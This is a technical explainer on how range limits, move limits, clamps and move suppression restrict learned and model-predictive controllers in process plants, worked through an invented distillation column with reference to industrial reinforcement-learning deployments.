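# Move limits, rate clamps and operating envelopes as limits on learned process controllers

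## How a learned controller reaches the valves, and what can limit it

Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure flows, levels, temperatures and pressures, and controllers adjust valves to keep those measurements near their setpoints, the values the operators want. Most controllers follow a rule that an engineer chose and tuned. A learned controller, also called a policy, follows a rule that a training program fitted to data or found by trial and error, usually a neural network. Engineers cannot check such a rule line by line, so when a plant lets a learned controller choose setpoints, they start by restricting its authority, meaning how far, how fast and over which variables it may act. They loosen the restrictions as they gain experience with it, as they have long done with new conventional controllers. The restrictions protect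 the plant, but they also change how the control loop behaves and may hide what the controller would do with more freedom.

### From the valve to the setpoint

The example throughout is an invented distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom, vapour rises through a stack of perforated trays, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest, called reflux, flows back down the column. More steam heats the trays and more reflux cools them. The temperature of one well-chosen tray gives a fair indication of how pure the products are.

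The valve on the steam line is at the bottom of the control hierarchy. The basic loop directly above it measures the steam flow, compares it with a setpoint (the value somebody wants) and moves the valve to remove the difference. Most basic loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds up a term for the present error, a term for the error accumulated over time and a term for how fast the error is changing. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) traces the method to the 1920s and 1930s. Plants had begun with one operator for each valve. The first on–off controllers made the process oscillate, proportional control left a lasting offset, and the integral term removed it.

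The distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, runs these loops and sends the signals to the valves. Basic loops far outnumber advanced controllers. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026), a presentation for the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, describes a mining company with 3,000 basic regulatory controllers and 100 advanced ones.

Advanced controllers usually write setpoints for the basic loops rather than move the valves directly. Engineers call it cascade control when one controller sets the setpoint of another. In the column, a supervisory controller reads the tray temperature once a minute and writes new setpoints for the steam-flow and reflux-flow loops, which then move their valves within seconds. The tray temperature is a controlled variable (CV), a measured quantity that the controller should hold at a target or within limits. The two flow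 setpoints are manipulated variables (MVs), the quantities it may change. These labels depend on the layer. For the steam-flow loop, the flow is the CV and the valve position is the MV.

Limiting a setpoint therefore does not limit the valve. If the steam supply pressure falls, the flow loop will open the valve as far as needed to maintain the flow, even though the supervisory controller has not changed the setpoint.

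### Predictive controllers and learned ones

For processes with many interacting variables, the established supervisory controller is model predictive control (MPC). Seborg and colleagues (2011) describe its cycle in the textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control*. At each sampling instant, the controller uses a process model to predict future values of the CVs. It calculates the sequence of moves that would best bring those predictions to their targets, applies only the first move, then takes new measurements and plans again. It uses the gap between the latest measurement and the model's prediction of it to shift all later predictions, which corrects for part of the model's error. According to a survey they cite, there were more than 4,500 MPC applications by the end of 1999, most of them in refineries and petrochemical plants.

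A learned policy usually does no planning while it runs. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) treats a policy as a mapping from the state of the process to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. In operation, the computer feeds the current measurements into the policy's network and reads off the result. Most of the computation happens earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts, the process or a simulator of it returns the next state and a penalty (for missing a setpoint or using energy, for example), and an algorithm adjusts the network to lower the total penalty over time. Many RL papers instead describe maximising a reward, which is the penalty with its sign reversed.

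RL algorithms need many trials, so engineers usually train them on a simulator, which may itself be built from data. In the workflow in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a deep-learning program turns two years of process history into a simulator, RL trains a policy on it, and an on-site computer runs the finished policy. Such a simulator has little data on conditions outside those in which the operators ran the plant during those two years.

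### How far reinforcement learning has got

RL now controls equipment in working process plants, though apparently not in many. Bloor and colleagues found "a persistent gap" between success in simulation and industrial deployment, and they suggest the reason may be the number of trials RL needs. They also describe some real installations, including one in which a policy for controlling acidity in open photobioreactors (tanks for growing microalgae) learned first from the records of a PID controller and then adjusted itself daily on the real process.

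One distillation column has now run under RL for years. It makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at the Yokkaichi plant of the Japanese company ENEOS Materials. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators set two of the column's valves by hand because neither the DCS nor the site's advanced controllers had been able to control them automatically. Yokogawa trained a policy on a simulator. Operators first typed the policy's suggested values into the DCS themselves, and then the policy moved the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption after a field test of almost a year, and called this the world's first formal adoption of RL for direct control of a plant. By July 2026, Chai had reported three years of full operation and a 40 per cent cut in steam use.

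Those figures come from the vendor and its customer, and the earlier control was manual, so they are weak evidence of how the policy would perform against a working predictive controller. The site had tried a predictive controller without success. Staff recall that during the 35 days, operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The site's remedy for trouble was to switch the policy off and return to normal DCS operation. Yokogawa says the policy controlled the two valves and gives a band of plus or minus 5 per cent around the target level, but it gives no range or move limit for either valve.

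A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several RL policies together control the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa (2025) introduced them section by section in three phases and connected them to the DCS to use the plant's existing safety functions. In the first results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases. A detailed evaluation is still under way.

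On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling CENTUM R7.02, a version of its control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, adds that the system's RL controller runs as a block in the same field station as the PID loops. If that is right, a plant no longer needs a separate computer to run a policy.

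Researchers remain more cautious. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) draws on a live deployment at a research factory and anticipates further technical, organisational and economic difficulties in production plants. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) proposes a statistical test for trained policies with three outcomes: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain and leave the process to a PID or MPC controller. Its false clearance rate was 4.4 per cent on a papermaking process and the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated chemical plant. A test like this is used to decide whether a policy runs at all. Authority limits allow a middle option, in which the policy runs on the real plant with little room to do harm.

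### Range, move size and choice of variables

The simplest restriction is to limit which MVs the new controller can change. Engineers might give it the steam setpoint and leave the reflux setpoint with the operators. For each MV the controller can change, engineers can set a range limit, which fixes the lowest and highest allowed values, and a move limit, which fixes the largest change allowed in one control interval.

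In the example column, the steam setpoint starts at 20.0 tonnes per hour (t/h). In the first stage, the controller can set it between 19.0 and 21.0 t/h and move it by up to 0.1 t/h per one-minute interval. The engineers hope to widen the range later to 16.0 to 24.0 t/h and raise the move limit to 0.5 t/h. Each additional t/h of steam eventually raises the tray temperature by 4 °C, so by changing steam alone, the controller can shift the temperature from its starting point by at most 4 °C in either direction in the first stage and 16 °C under the final limits.

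Two quantities need separate names here. The requested action is what the controller asked for, and the applied action is what reached the process after all limits. Write r(k) for the request in interval k, a(k) for the applied value, Δ for the move limit, and L and H for the ends of the range. The first step clips the request to the previous applied value plus or minus the move limit:

v(k) = min( max( r(k), a(k−1) − Δ ), a(k−1) + Δ )

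The second step clips the result to the range:

a(k) = min( max( v(k), L ), H )

The formula measures each move from the previous *applied* value. If it used the previous request instead, a controller that requested 21.0 twice in a row would get 20.1 in the first interval and 21.0 in the second, a move of 0.9, because the request had not changed.

With the formula as written, a steady request for 21.0 yields 20.1 after one minute, 20.2 after two, and 21.0 only after ten. The tray temperature reaches its new value later still, because the column also takes time to respond. The table shows the results for that request and for a larger change, assuming that the controller repeats each request every minute.

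| Minute | Request 21.0, first-stage limits | Request 24.0, first-stage limits | Request 24.0, final limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 24.0 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| 15 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 24.0 |

Under the first-stage limits, the two requests produce the same steam flow minute by minute, rising gently and stopping at 21.0. If the limits allowed it, one of the requests would eventually heat the tray by 16 °C. Only a record of the requested actions would reveal this, because the plant behaves the same way in both cases.

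The order of the two clipping steps matters only when the previous applied value is outside the range, which can happen if somebody narrows the range during operation. For example, an operator might lower the upper limit to 20.5 t/h while the setpoint is at 20.8 and the controller's output stays at 20.8. If the range step comes last, the setpoint drops by 0.3 t/h in one interval, three times the move limit. If the move-limit step comes last, the setpoint takes three intervals to return to the range.

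### Limits inside the calculation and clamps outside it

The same limits can enter a control system in different places. MPC can include them in the problem it solves. Seborg and colleagues list respecting input constraints and avoiding excessive input movement among its objectives, and the calculation can also penalize large moves. Suppose the column needs another 1.0 t/h of steam. An MPC controller with the 0.1 limit in its calculation plans a ramp of ten moves, predicts the resulting temperature, and can cut the reflux during the ramp if reflux is also one of its MVs.

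A limit binds when the applied action differs from what the controller would have done without it. The limit on this MPC controller binds during the ramp, but the requested and applied actions still match because every request is already within the limit. To see the limit's effect, an engineer would have to repeat the calculation without it.

A clamp is a range or rate limit that acts on the signal after the controller has computed it. Suppose a policy trained without a move limit outputs a steam setpoint of 21.0 t/h, and the clamp passes 20.1. A minute later the tray is still too cold, so the policy outputs 21.0 again, or more. It was trained in a simulator where the steam setpoint changed at once, so it doesn't allow for a ten-minute ramp. How much this matters depends partly on the policy's inputs. If they include the measured steam flow, the policy at least has correct information about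 the plant. A policy that receives its own last output instead responds as if the column were getting 21.0 t/h of steam when it is getting 20.1.

Engineers can also put the clamp into the simulator, so that the policy learns with it in place. The mathematical framework in Bloor and colleagues' survey allows this, because the set of permitted actions may depend on the current state. If the state includes the previous applied value, that set can be the interval a(k−1) ± Δ, cut off at L and H. A penalty on large moves in the training objective is a weaker substitute. Bloor and colleagues point out that penalties do not guarantee strict compliance and that good penalty weights are hard to find, so engineers who relied on one would still want the clamp. A safety filter, a program that replaces an unsafe request with a nearby safe one, acts after the policy has made its request, like the clamp,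 and the policy may have trained with or without it.

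## Move suppression and maximum move size when a predictive controller is commissioned

Engineers can keep an MPC controller's moves small by setting a maximum move size or by using move suppression, which penalizes movement inside the calculation so that the controller makes a large move only when it removes a large error. Many controllers offer both. The two methods affect the loop quite differently, but they produce the same gentle-looking steps on a trend chart, and the difference tends to show only when someone loosens the limits.

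### The objective and its hard limits

Dynamic matrix control (DMC), a form of MPC that Shell developed in the 1970s, builds its process model from step tests. Engineers raise one MV by a unit, hold it there, and record how far each CV has moved after one interval, two intervals and so on until it settles. Those numbers fill the dynamic matrix, G. Multiplying G by a list of planned moves gives the expected change in the CV. With one MV and one CV, the controller looks for the moves that minimise

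J = Σ (predicted error)² + λ Σ (planned move)²

The first sum covers the predicted errors over future intervals, usually until the process has settled. The second covers the planned moves. Liu and Sharma, in *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, give 8 to 14 planned moves per MV for Aspen's DMC software, spread over about half the settling time. The factor λ is the move suppression. In a larger controller, each CV has its own weight and each MV has its own suppression factor.

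Suppression values from two software packages may not be comparable. In the dissertation *A systematic approach to the tuning of multivariable Dynamic Matrix Control (DMC)*, Gous (2011) produces the same penalty by adding matrix rows that give K times each move a target of zero. Each squared move is then weighted by K², so a suppression of 4 in that notation is a λ of 16.

The hard limits stand beside the objective. For every planned move m(j) and every resulting setpoint u(j),

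−Δ ≤ m(j) ≤ Δ and L ≤ u(j) ≤ H

with Δ, L and H as in the clipping formula. No saving in predicted error can buy a way past these. Seborg and colleagues note that limits on the CVs are usually soft instead: the calculation may exceed them at a price, because a big disturbance can leave no set of moves that would keep a temperature within bounds, and a problem with no solution produces no moves at all.

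Without the hard limits, the best moves follow from one matrix equation, (GᵀG + λI)m = Gᵀe, where e lists the errors that would remain if the controller did nothing and I is the identity matrix. Adding the limits means the computer has to solve a small optimisation problem at every interval.

Commercial controllers usually first calculate, from prices and limits, where the MVs and CVs should eventually settle, and then plan a path to that point. Both calculations use the range limits, so narrowing a range can change the settling point. In Gous's account, move suppression affects only the path, because extra terms force the plan to end at the chosen settling point.

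### One move, worked by hand

The example column shows the difference with very little arithmetic. Suppose the controller plans a single steam move m, and pretend that the tray responds fully within the minute. The tray is e degrees too cold and each t/h of steam warms it by g degrees. The controller minimises

(e − gm)² + λm²

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = ge / (g² + λ)

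With g = 4 and an error of 4 °C, the request is 1.0 t/h at λ = 0, enough to remove the whole error in one move, and 0.5 t/h at λ = 16. The first-stage move limit reduces both to 0.1 t/h. The table gives the requests and the applied moves in t/h, with the λ = 0 controller first in each pair.

| Tray error | Request, λ = 0 | Request, λ = 16 | Applied, limit 0.1 | Applied, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
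| 0.4 °C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.10 and 0.05 |
| 0.8 °C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| 2.0 °C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.25 |
| 4.0 °C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The limit starts to bind when the error exceeds Δ(g² + λ)/g, which is 0.4 °C for the unsuppressed controller and 0.8 °C for the suppressed one. At errors of 0.8 °C or more, both controllers make the maximum move, so λ can't be inferred from the applied moves. At 0.4 °C, the limit doesn't change either controller's move, and the unsuppressed controller moves the steam twice as far as the suppressed one because of the difference in λ.

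(With a single move, clipping the answer afterwards gives the same result as putting the limit inside the calculation. With several moves or several MVs it generally doesn't, because the calculation can then make up the shortfall elsewhere.)

Now let the model be wrong, with a true gain of g* where the controller assumes 4. After each move, the error that remains is the old one multiplied by

1 − g*g / (g² + λ)

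Move suppression slows the controller but makes it more tolerant of model error. If the model is right, the unsuppressed controller (λ = 0) removes the error in one minute, while the suppressed one (λ = 16) halves it every minute. If the true gain is 8, the unsuppressed controller overshoots by exactly the original error and oscillates indefinitely, while the suppressed one removes the error in one minute. If the true gain is 10, the error under λ = 0 changes sign and grows by half with each move, while under λ = 16 it shrinks to a quarter of its size each time.

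A move limit gives a different kind of protection, capping the size of an oscillation without making the controller stable. In the unstable case, with a true gain of 10 and λ = 0, adding the 0.1 t/h limit lets the swings grow only until the requested moves exceed it. The steam then steps up and down by 0.1 t/h every minute and the tray temperature swings through 1 °C, which on a real column could pass for noise. When the engineers raise the limit to 0.5 t/h, the same controller swings the tray temperature through 5 °C.

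If the model has the sign of the gain wrong, neither suppression nor a move limit stops the error from growing. The multiplier is then larger than 1 for every λ, and a large λ or a move limit only slows the growth. The range limit stops it once the controller has pushed the steam setpoint to 19.0 or 21.0 t/h. The setpoint stays there, with the tray 4 °C further from its target than at the start.

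### What suppression costs and what it buys

Seborg and colleagues measured how much move suppression worsens control in a simulated distillation column, where the controller adjusts reflux and steam to control the compositions of the top and bottom products. Each run contained a setpoint change, a 30 per cent rise in feed and a return to the original feed. Raising the suppression factor from 0.1 to 10 made the moves smoother but increased the accumulated error from 34.5 to 54.6 for the bottom product and from 11.9 to 28.9 for the top. At the higher factor, the predictive controller did worse on both products than the two ordinary feedback loops it would replace, which had errors of 50.8 for the bottom and 11.5 for the top on the same test.

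In the same simulations, both MVs had narrow ranges. One controller included these hard limits in its calculation, along with limits on the compositions. Another ignored the ranges, and the simulated equipment cut its moves short. The two controllers had nearly the same error, which Seborg and colleagues call somewhat surprising in their textbook. They explain that both controllers spent much of the time with one MV at its limit, which left only the other free. On larger problems, with perhaps ten MVs, they expect a controller that accounts for the limits to do better.

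What suppression buys, besides tolerance of gain errors, is better numerical conditioning. On a high-purity column, steam and reflux have nearly equal and opposite effects on both products. Changing one product without the other then takes large, opposing moves whose size depends on small differences between entries in the model. The matrix GᵀG is close to having no inverse, and a slight error in the model or a measurement can change the computed moves a great deal. The condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, limits how far such errors can grow. Adding λ to the diagonal adds λ to every eigenvalue:

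condition number = (μmax + λ) / (μmin + λ)

Short (2016), in *Move Suppression Calculation for Well-Conditioned MPC*, solves this for λ. For a target condition number C,

λ = (μmax − Cμmin) / (C − 1)

or zero if that comes out negative. In one of Short's simulated processes, with six planned moves, the largest eigenvalue was about 431 and the smallest about 0.000045, a ratio of more than nine million. A λ of 0.86 brought it down to 500. That is tiny next to 431, so the moves the model predicts well hardly change, while the poorly determined ones shrink sharply. Hard limits leave the matrix as it was. They can stop a wild move from reaching the plant, but the calculation still asks for it or runs into the limit trying.

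Short compared this λ with the 0.43 that an older, popular formula by Shridhar and Cooper gives for the same process. A λ of 0.43 left the condition number at about 1,000, twice the target. Short then changed the process gain, time constant and delay by 10 per cent each way and added measurement noise. With λ at 0.43, the disturbance to the controller's moves was on average about double that with the larger λ, but the disturbance to the controlled temperature or flow was only about 6 per cent greater. The loop became unstable when the true gain reached 2.18 times the model's, compared with 2.22 times for the larger λ. In this example, better conditioning mainly reduced the disturbance to the controller's moves and added very little to the stability margin.

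### How engineers pick the number

Engineers mostly set move suppression by guessing, simulating and adjusting. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, show why this takes so long. On a controller with one MV and one CV, they had to change the penalty by a factor of ten to get a visibly different response. After ruling out the two most aggressive settings, an engineer would still have to choose a value between 10 and 1,000. Equal increases in suppression can also have unequal effects. Gous found that raising it from 1 to 5 slowed an MV far more than raising it from 9 to 13. The suppression factors also interact, because when one MV slows down, the others that affect the same CVs have to compensate.

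In *Using MV overshoot as a tuning metric in choosing DMC move suppression*, Gous and de Vaal asked eight control engineers to tune the same two simulated controllers with no guidance on what counted as good tuning. For the first MV of a distillation column, the engineers' guesses at move suppression ranged from 0.02 to 100, and years of experience made no clear difference. On the second plant, a reactor, the more experienced engineers chose more cautious values.

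Gous and de Vaal's remedy is to tune for the shape of the planned moves. If the column eventually needs 1.0 t/h more steam, a plan that raises the flow by 1.2 t/h and then brings it back has an MV overshoot of 20 per cent. This percentage depends on the tuning and not on the size of the upset, because a bigger error scales up the whole plan. In one controller, suppression factors of 1, 5, 9 and 13 gave overshoots of 30.7, 7.0, 1.3 and 0 per cent. A search program adjusts the factors until every MV has the overshoot the engineer wants.

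They recommend 20 per cent MV overshoot as the aggressive end of the scale. They advise engineers who distrust their model to move towards the cautious end, where the MV glides to its final value without overshoot. For the distillation column, 20 per cent overshoot required factors of 2.5, 14.4 and 14.2, and no overshoot required 17.6, 442 and 58.2. They say that most engineers feel uncomfortable with any factor below 1 or above 20, a range that excludes 442 and 58.2. When they doubled the reactor's true gains without updating the controller's model, the controller tended to cycle at the aggressive settings and did not cycle at the most cautious.

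This gives engineers a common scale they lacked, but the evidence comes from two simulated plants. Short adds that the percentage has no meaning for processes that never settle by themselves, such as a tank level. The scale also assumes that the MVs are free to move. A plan that starts at 20.0 t/h, needs 1.0 t/h more and overshoots by 20 per cent would reach 21.2 t/h, but the first-stage range ends at 21.0 t/h. An engineer who tunes by overshoot therefore has to do so in simulation, with the commissioning limits off.

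Formulas and software defaults are also available. Forbes and colleagues report that many vendors supply default values or automatic tuning, although Ionescu and Copot (2019) judge that automatic tuning of MPC has developed little in recent decades. None of these methods is presented as giving final values, and Gous and de Vaal expect to refine theirs on the plant.

A trained policy has no move suppression factor to adjust. Its nearest equivalent is the penalty on moves in the training objective, and changing that requires retraining. An engineer who finds an MPC controller too aggressive can raise λ and see the result within minutes. With a policy, the engineer can often adjust only the clamp, which has little effect on behaviour near the target, as the one-move example shows.

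### From simulation to a closed loop

Commissioning starts in the simulator. In the interview series *Model Predictive Control - Past, Present and Future*, Mark Darby, a control consultant, considers settling behaviour before the speed of the moves. A manipulated variable that ends up moving in the wrong direction suggests an error in the model's gains. In *MPC*, Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou also simulate the combinations of limits they expect the plant to encounter. Such simulations usually use the controller's own model as the plant, so they can expose contradictions within the model but not differences between the model and the real column. One simple way around this is to double the simulated gains, as Gous and de Vaal did.

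Next the controller runs on live measurements with its outputs disconnected, which Seborg and colleagues call prediction mode. The existing control system keeps running the plant while the engineers compare the new controller's predictions with the measurements. Once the predictions look right, they check whether the calculated moves look reasonable. Controller software often has a setting for this stage. In the "warm" state in GE Vernova's *General Parameters*, the controller runs but outputs only the current MV values. MathWorks describes a similar arrangement, in which the controller keeps updating its internal estimate of the plant from the real MV values while the optimisation is off. In its example, the plant returns smoothly to its target when automatic control resumes.

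This stage can show the sign and size of the first move, but not the effect of a sequence of moves. If the tray stays 4 °C too cold, the controller with λ = 16 will request another 0.5 t/h every minute, because nobody carries out the requests. A learned policy usually produces no predictions to compare with the instruments, so the engineers can check only its requested actions. The Yokkaichi operators typed the policy's suggestions into the DCS by hand, so they also saw the effects.

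Engineers then close the loop, customarily with narrow ranges and small move limits, and often with only some of the MVs. The first check is whether each MV moves its CVs in the right direction and by about the right amount. In the example column, five moves of 0.1 t/h should eventually warm the tray by 2 °C. If it warms by 4 °C, the true gain is twice the model's and the unsuppressed controller is at the edge of instability, even though nothing on the trend looks alarming.

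Limits can also be too tight for this check. Greg McMillan, one of Darby's interviewers, offers a rule of thumb that the step in a plant test should be more than five times the valve's dead band (the change in signal to which the valve does not respond) and should produce a response five times the measurement noise. If the tray reading varies by 0.5 °C, the response should be 2.5 °C, which takes a little over 0.6 t/h of steam. The first-stage range of plus or minus 1.0 t/h allows a step of that size, but a range of plus or minus 0.5 t/h would not.

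When a narrow range stops an MV from moving further, an MPC controller relies on the remaining MVs. Darby and colleagues warn that these are often the weaker ones, and that with a poorly conditioned model the controller can then make excessive changes and may set the plant cycling. Forbes and colleagues describe a milder case on a paper machine with two steam pressures as MVs and two moisture readings as CVs. When one pressure reached its limit, the controller, by design, let the first moisture reading drift off target to bring the second closer to its target. That was the right trade-off, but it could look like a mistake to an operator used to separate loops. Operators who lose confidence at this stage may switch the controller off whenever they don't understand what it is doing.

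Darby and colleagues estimate that commissioning takes two to three weeks, with 50 to 70 per cent of the effort going into the models. Engineers switch out some models and correct the gains of others. Gous and de Vaal say that engineers often use a quicker fix, raising the move suppression until the trouble goes away, which leaves the controller badly tuned. Darby said in the interview, "You can't just increase move suppression." In the one-move formula, a larger λ makes the controller tolerate a model gain that is too low, but it cannot correct a gain with the wrong sign or a settling point that the controller calculated from wrong gains.

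### Where the starting limits come from

Published accounts document the order of these steps well but give little guidance on the ranges and move limits to use. Seborg and colleagues go from checking the calculated moves to closing the loop without suggesting a starting range, a first move limit or a test for widening either. Darby and colleagues give durations and shares of effort but no limits. The practitioners' book *Advanced Control Unleashed* says that information on how to commission and tune an MPC controller "has been lacking". The habit of starting with narrow limits and widening them in steps seems to rest on custom and on each engineer's judgement of the plant. It is sensible, but these accounts offer no evidence that one schedule works better than another.

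A course exercise in APMonitor's *Dynamic Control Tuning* has separate settings for the range (0 to 10), the maximum move (1.5 per cycle) and the movement penalty (0.1). But these values are for a classroom problem, and the maximum move is 15 per cent of the full range per cycle, compared with 5 per cent under the first-stage limits in the example column.

The textbook's rule for choosing the size of plant-test steps is more useful. Seborg and colleagues find the largest safe step in an MV by dividing the largest acceptable change in the CV by the estimated gain. If the tray temperature can change by 4 °C, and each t/h changes it by 4 °C, the largest step is 1.0 t/h, which is how far the first-stage range extends on either side of 20.0 t/h. The same arithmetic justifies a starting range in a way that somebody else can check. It covers only the effect after the process settles. Seborg and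 colleagues warn that a CV can still cross its limit before then, and with several MVs the effects add up.

Seborg and colleagues recommend tracking the share of its running time that a controller spends with an MV at a limit, which is the closest thing to a published measure for deciding when to widen the limits. They set no threshold, and a high share could mean that the range is too narrow or that the controller is moving the MV too aggressively. Judging by the one-move table, if the move limit was binding for most of the first stage, the engineers have hardly tested their choice of λ, so they should run the simulator with the new limits before entering them in the plant. They should also raise the move limit and widen the range on separate days so that they can tell which change caused any effect they see.

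Engineers can learn only so much during commissioning. Darby and colleagues point out that some combinations of limits arise only in certain seasons. A controller commissioned over three mild weeks in spring may already have its widest range when the cooling water warms up in summer. It would then run in those conditions for the first time with most of its protection removed.

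## Starting with few manipulated variables and running with some out of service

A controller may have fewer manipulated variables (MVs) than its designers planned for because engineers are adding them one at a time, a valve has stuck, or an operator has taken back control of a loop. MPC software handles this by recalculating with the MVs that remain, but a neural policy trained on the full set can't recalculate this way.

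### Degrees of freedom

Each MV that a controller can move freely gives it one degree of freedom, and holding a CV at a target uses one up. With steam alone, the controller on the example column can hold only the tray temperature. With steam and reflux, it can hold two CVs, provided the two MVs affect them differently enough. A CV that only has to stay between limits uses a degree of freedom only while it is at a limit, so a controller can handle more CVs than it has MVs. Seborg and colleagues' *Model Predictive Control* describes typical applications with up to about 20 MVs and 40 CVs.

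If too many CVs reach their limits at once, no combination of MV values can keep them all within limits. In Aspen's DMC3 software, as Liu and Sharma describe, engineers rank the CV limits in advance. The calculation satisfies the most important limits first and relaxes the others as little as possible. The suggested order is safety and environmental limits, then tank levels, then limits such as column flooding, then product quality. For limits of equal rank, engineers enter the size of error in each variable that would concern them equally. In a polymer example, an error of 3 °C in reactor temperature counts the same as an error of 3 kg/h in production.

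### When a predictive controller loses a variable

Before each calculation, an MPC controller checks which variables are available. If an operator has put the reflux loop in manual, the controller can't write its setpoint and has one fewer degree of freedom. But it can still read the reflux flow, and its model includes how reflux affects the products. It therefore treats reflux as a measured disturbance, adjusts the steam when the operator changes the reflux, and solves the optimisation again with the remaining manipulated variables. If it can't satisfy every limit, the ranking determines which ones it relaxes.

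CVs can drop out as well. *Model Predictive Control* distinguishes critical CVs from non-critical ones. If the sensor for a critical CV fails, the controller stops, either at once or after a set number of intervals. If the sensor for a non-critical CV fails, the controller can use the model's prediction in place of the measurement or leave the CV out.

When a manipulated variable is out of service, a large controller can move others in surprising ways. Forbes and colleagues warn that these moves may be correct or side effects of an unusual operating mode. They see a case for using several smaller controllers, whose reactions are easier to anticipate and which operators can switch off one at a time, but separate controllers no longer coordinate their moves across the whole process.

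### The column with its reflux frozen

A single tray temperature can't show how two MVs interact, so the next example returns to the simulated column in *Model Predictive Control*, with its two product compositions as CVs. Once the column settles, its model gives

top = 12.8R − 18.9S + 3.8F

bottom = 6.6R − 19.4S + 4.9F

R, S and F are changes in reflux, steam and feed flow, in the model's units. "Top" and "bottom" are the resulting changes, in percentage points, in the lighter component's share of each product. That share should be high in the top product and very low in the bottom product.

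Suppose the feed rises by 0.1. The table shows the final result of several responses.

| Response | Reflux | Steam | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +0.38 | +0.49 |
| Both MVs | +0.015 | +0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Steam alone, holding the bottom | 0 | +0.025 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Steam alone, holding the top | 0 | +0.020 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Steam alone, least squares | 0 | +0.023 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
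| Steam move meant for both MVs | 0 | +0.030 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Steam alone removes most of this disturbance because feed and steam affect the two products in similar proportions. But steam can't adjust one product without the other, since any increase that purifies the bottom product makes the top product less pure by almost as much.

An MPC controller that can no longer adjust the reflux will pick one of the three steam-alone rows, depending on how the engineers weighted the products. With equal weights and squared errors, it splits the deviation between the top and bottom products. If the calculation adds up the errors without squaring them, the whole deviation is in the top product, because steam affects the bottom slightly more. DMC3 offers both calculations.

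The last row shows a fixed policy that learned the ideal response to this disturbance with both MVs working. It requests the usual steam and the usual reflux, but only the steam arrives. The top product ends up twice as far off target as when the controller recalculates to hold the bottom, and the bottom product is off target too. Feedback doesn't repair this. If the policy applies its ideal two-MV correction again at every interval, the top and bottom errors cancel exactly in its steam output, so the steam stays where it is. Meanwhile the policy goes on requesting another 0.015 of reflux each time. (A real network isn't exactly linear, so it could do somewhat better or worse.)

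Freezing one MV can reverse the direction of the correct move for another. To raise the top by 0.1 and keep the bottom constant, a controller with both MVs adds 0.016 of reflux and 0.005 of steam. With the reflux frozen, the same steam increase lowers the top by 0.1. Raising the top by 0.1 then requires cutting the steam by 0.005, which makes the bottom product worse by 0.1.

The measured reflux flow is useful even when the controller can't change it. In this model, a change in reflux takes seven minutes to begin affecting the bottom product, and a change in steam takes three. If an operator raises the reflux, an MPC controller can therefore compensate with steam before the bottom composition changes. A policy that doesn't take the reflux flow as an input can react only after the composition has changed.

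### Substitutes that act too much alike

Sometimes another MV can replace the missing one. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) includes a simulated reactor in which deposits gradually reduce heat transfer until the cooling valve is fully open. Cooling alone can then no longer hold the temperature, so recovery requires lowering the inlet-flow setpoint, which reduces the heat to be removed.

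On the column, the feed could in principle replace the reflux if the units upstream could tolerate it. But feed and steam have such similar effects that separating those effects takes large moves. Raising the top by 0.1 with the bottom constant would require cutting the feed by 0.103 and the steam by 0.026. That steam move is about five times the size of the one needed when reflux is available.

Engineers commonly measure this problem with the relative gain and the condition number. The relative gain is an MV's effect on a CV with the other MV fixed, divided by its effect when the other MV moves to hold the other CV constant. With the better pairing in each case, it is 2.0 for reflux and steam and 4.9 for feed and steam. The condition number of the gain matrix (here the square root of the eigenvalue ratio used for move suppression) is 7.5 for reflux and steam and 41 for feed and steam. Liu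 and Sharma list relative gains below 5 as good and above 20 as nearly collinear, and cite a condition number of around 50 as the sign of a nearly singular system. The feed–steam pair is therefore just within the good range for relative gain, but its condition number is close to the level that indicates a nearly singular system. The relative gain is probably the better guide here, because the condition number changes with the choice of units.

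Nobody can check every combination of available variables at the design stage, so MPC software checks the conditioning while it runs. Some products then ignore directions in which even large moves barely affect the plant, while others rely on move suppression.

### From one variable to two

Suppose a controller has run well for a month with steam alone, and one unit of steam changed the bottom composition by 19.4. When the engineers add reflux to hold the top composition constant, the accompanying reflux moves cancel half of that effect and leave 9.7. Steam control that worked well alone may now be sluggish. Taking reflux out of service is more dangerous. If engineers tune a separate steam loop while the reflux loop is active, the steam loop's gain doubles when an operator puts the reflux in manual. In the one-move example under move suppression, a doubled gain brought the unsuppressed controller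 to the edge of instability.

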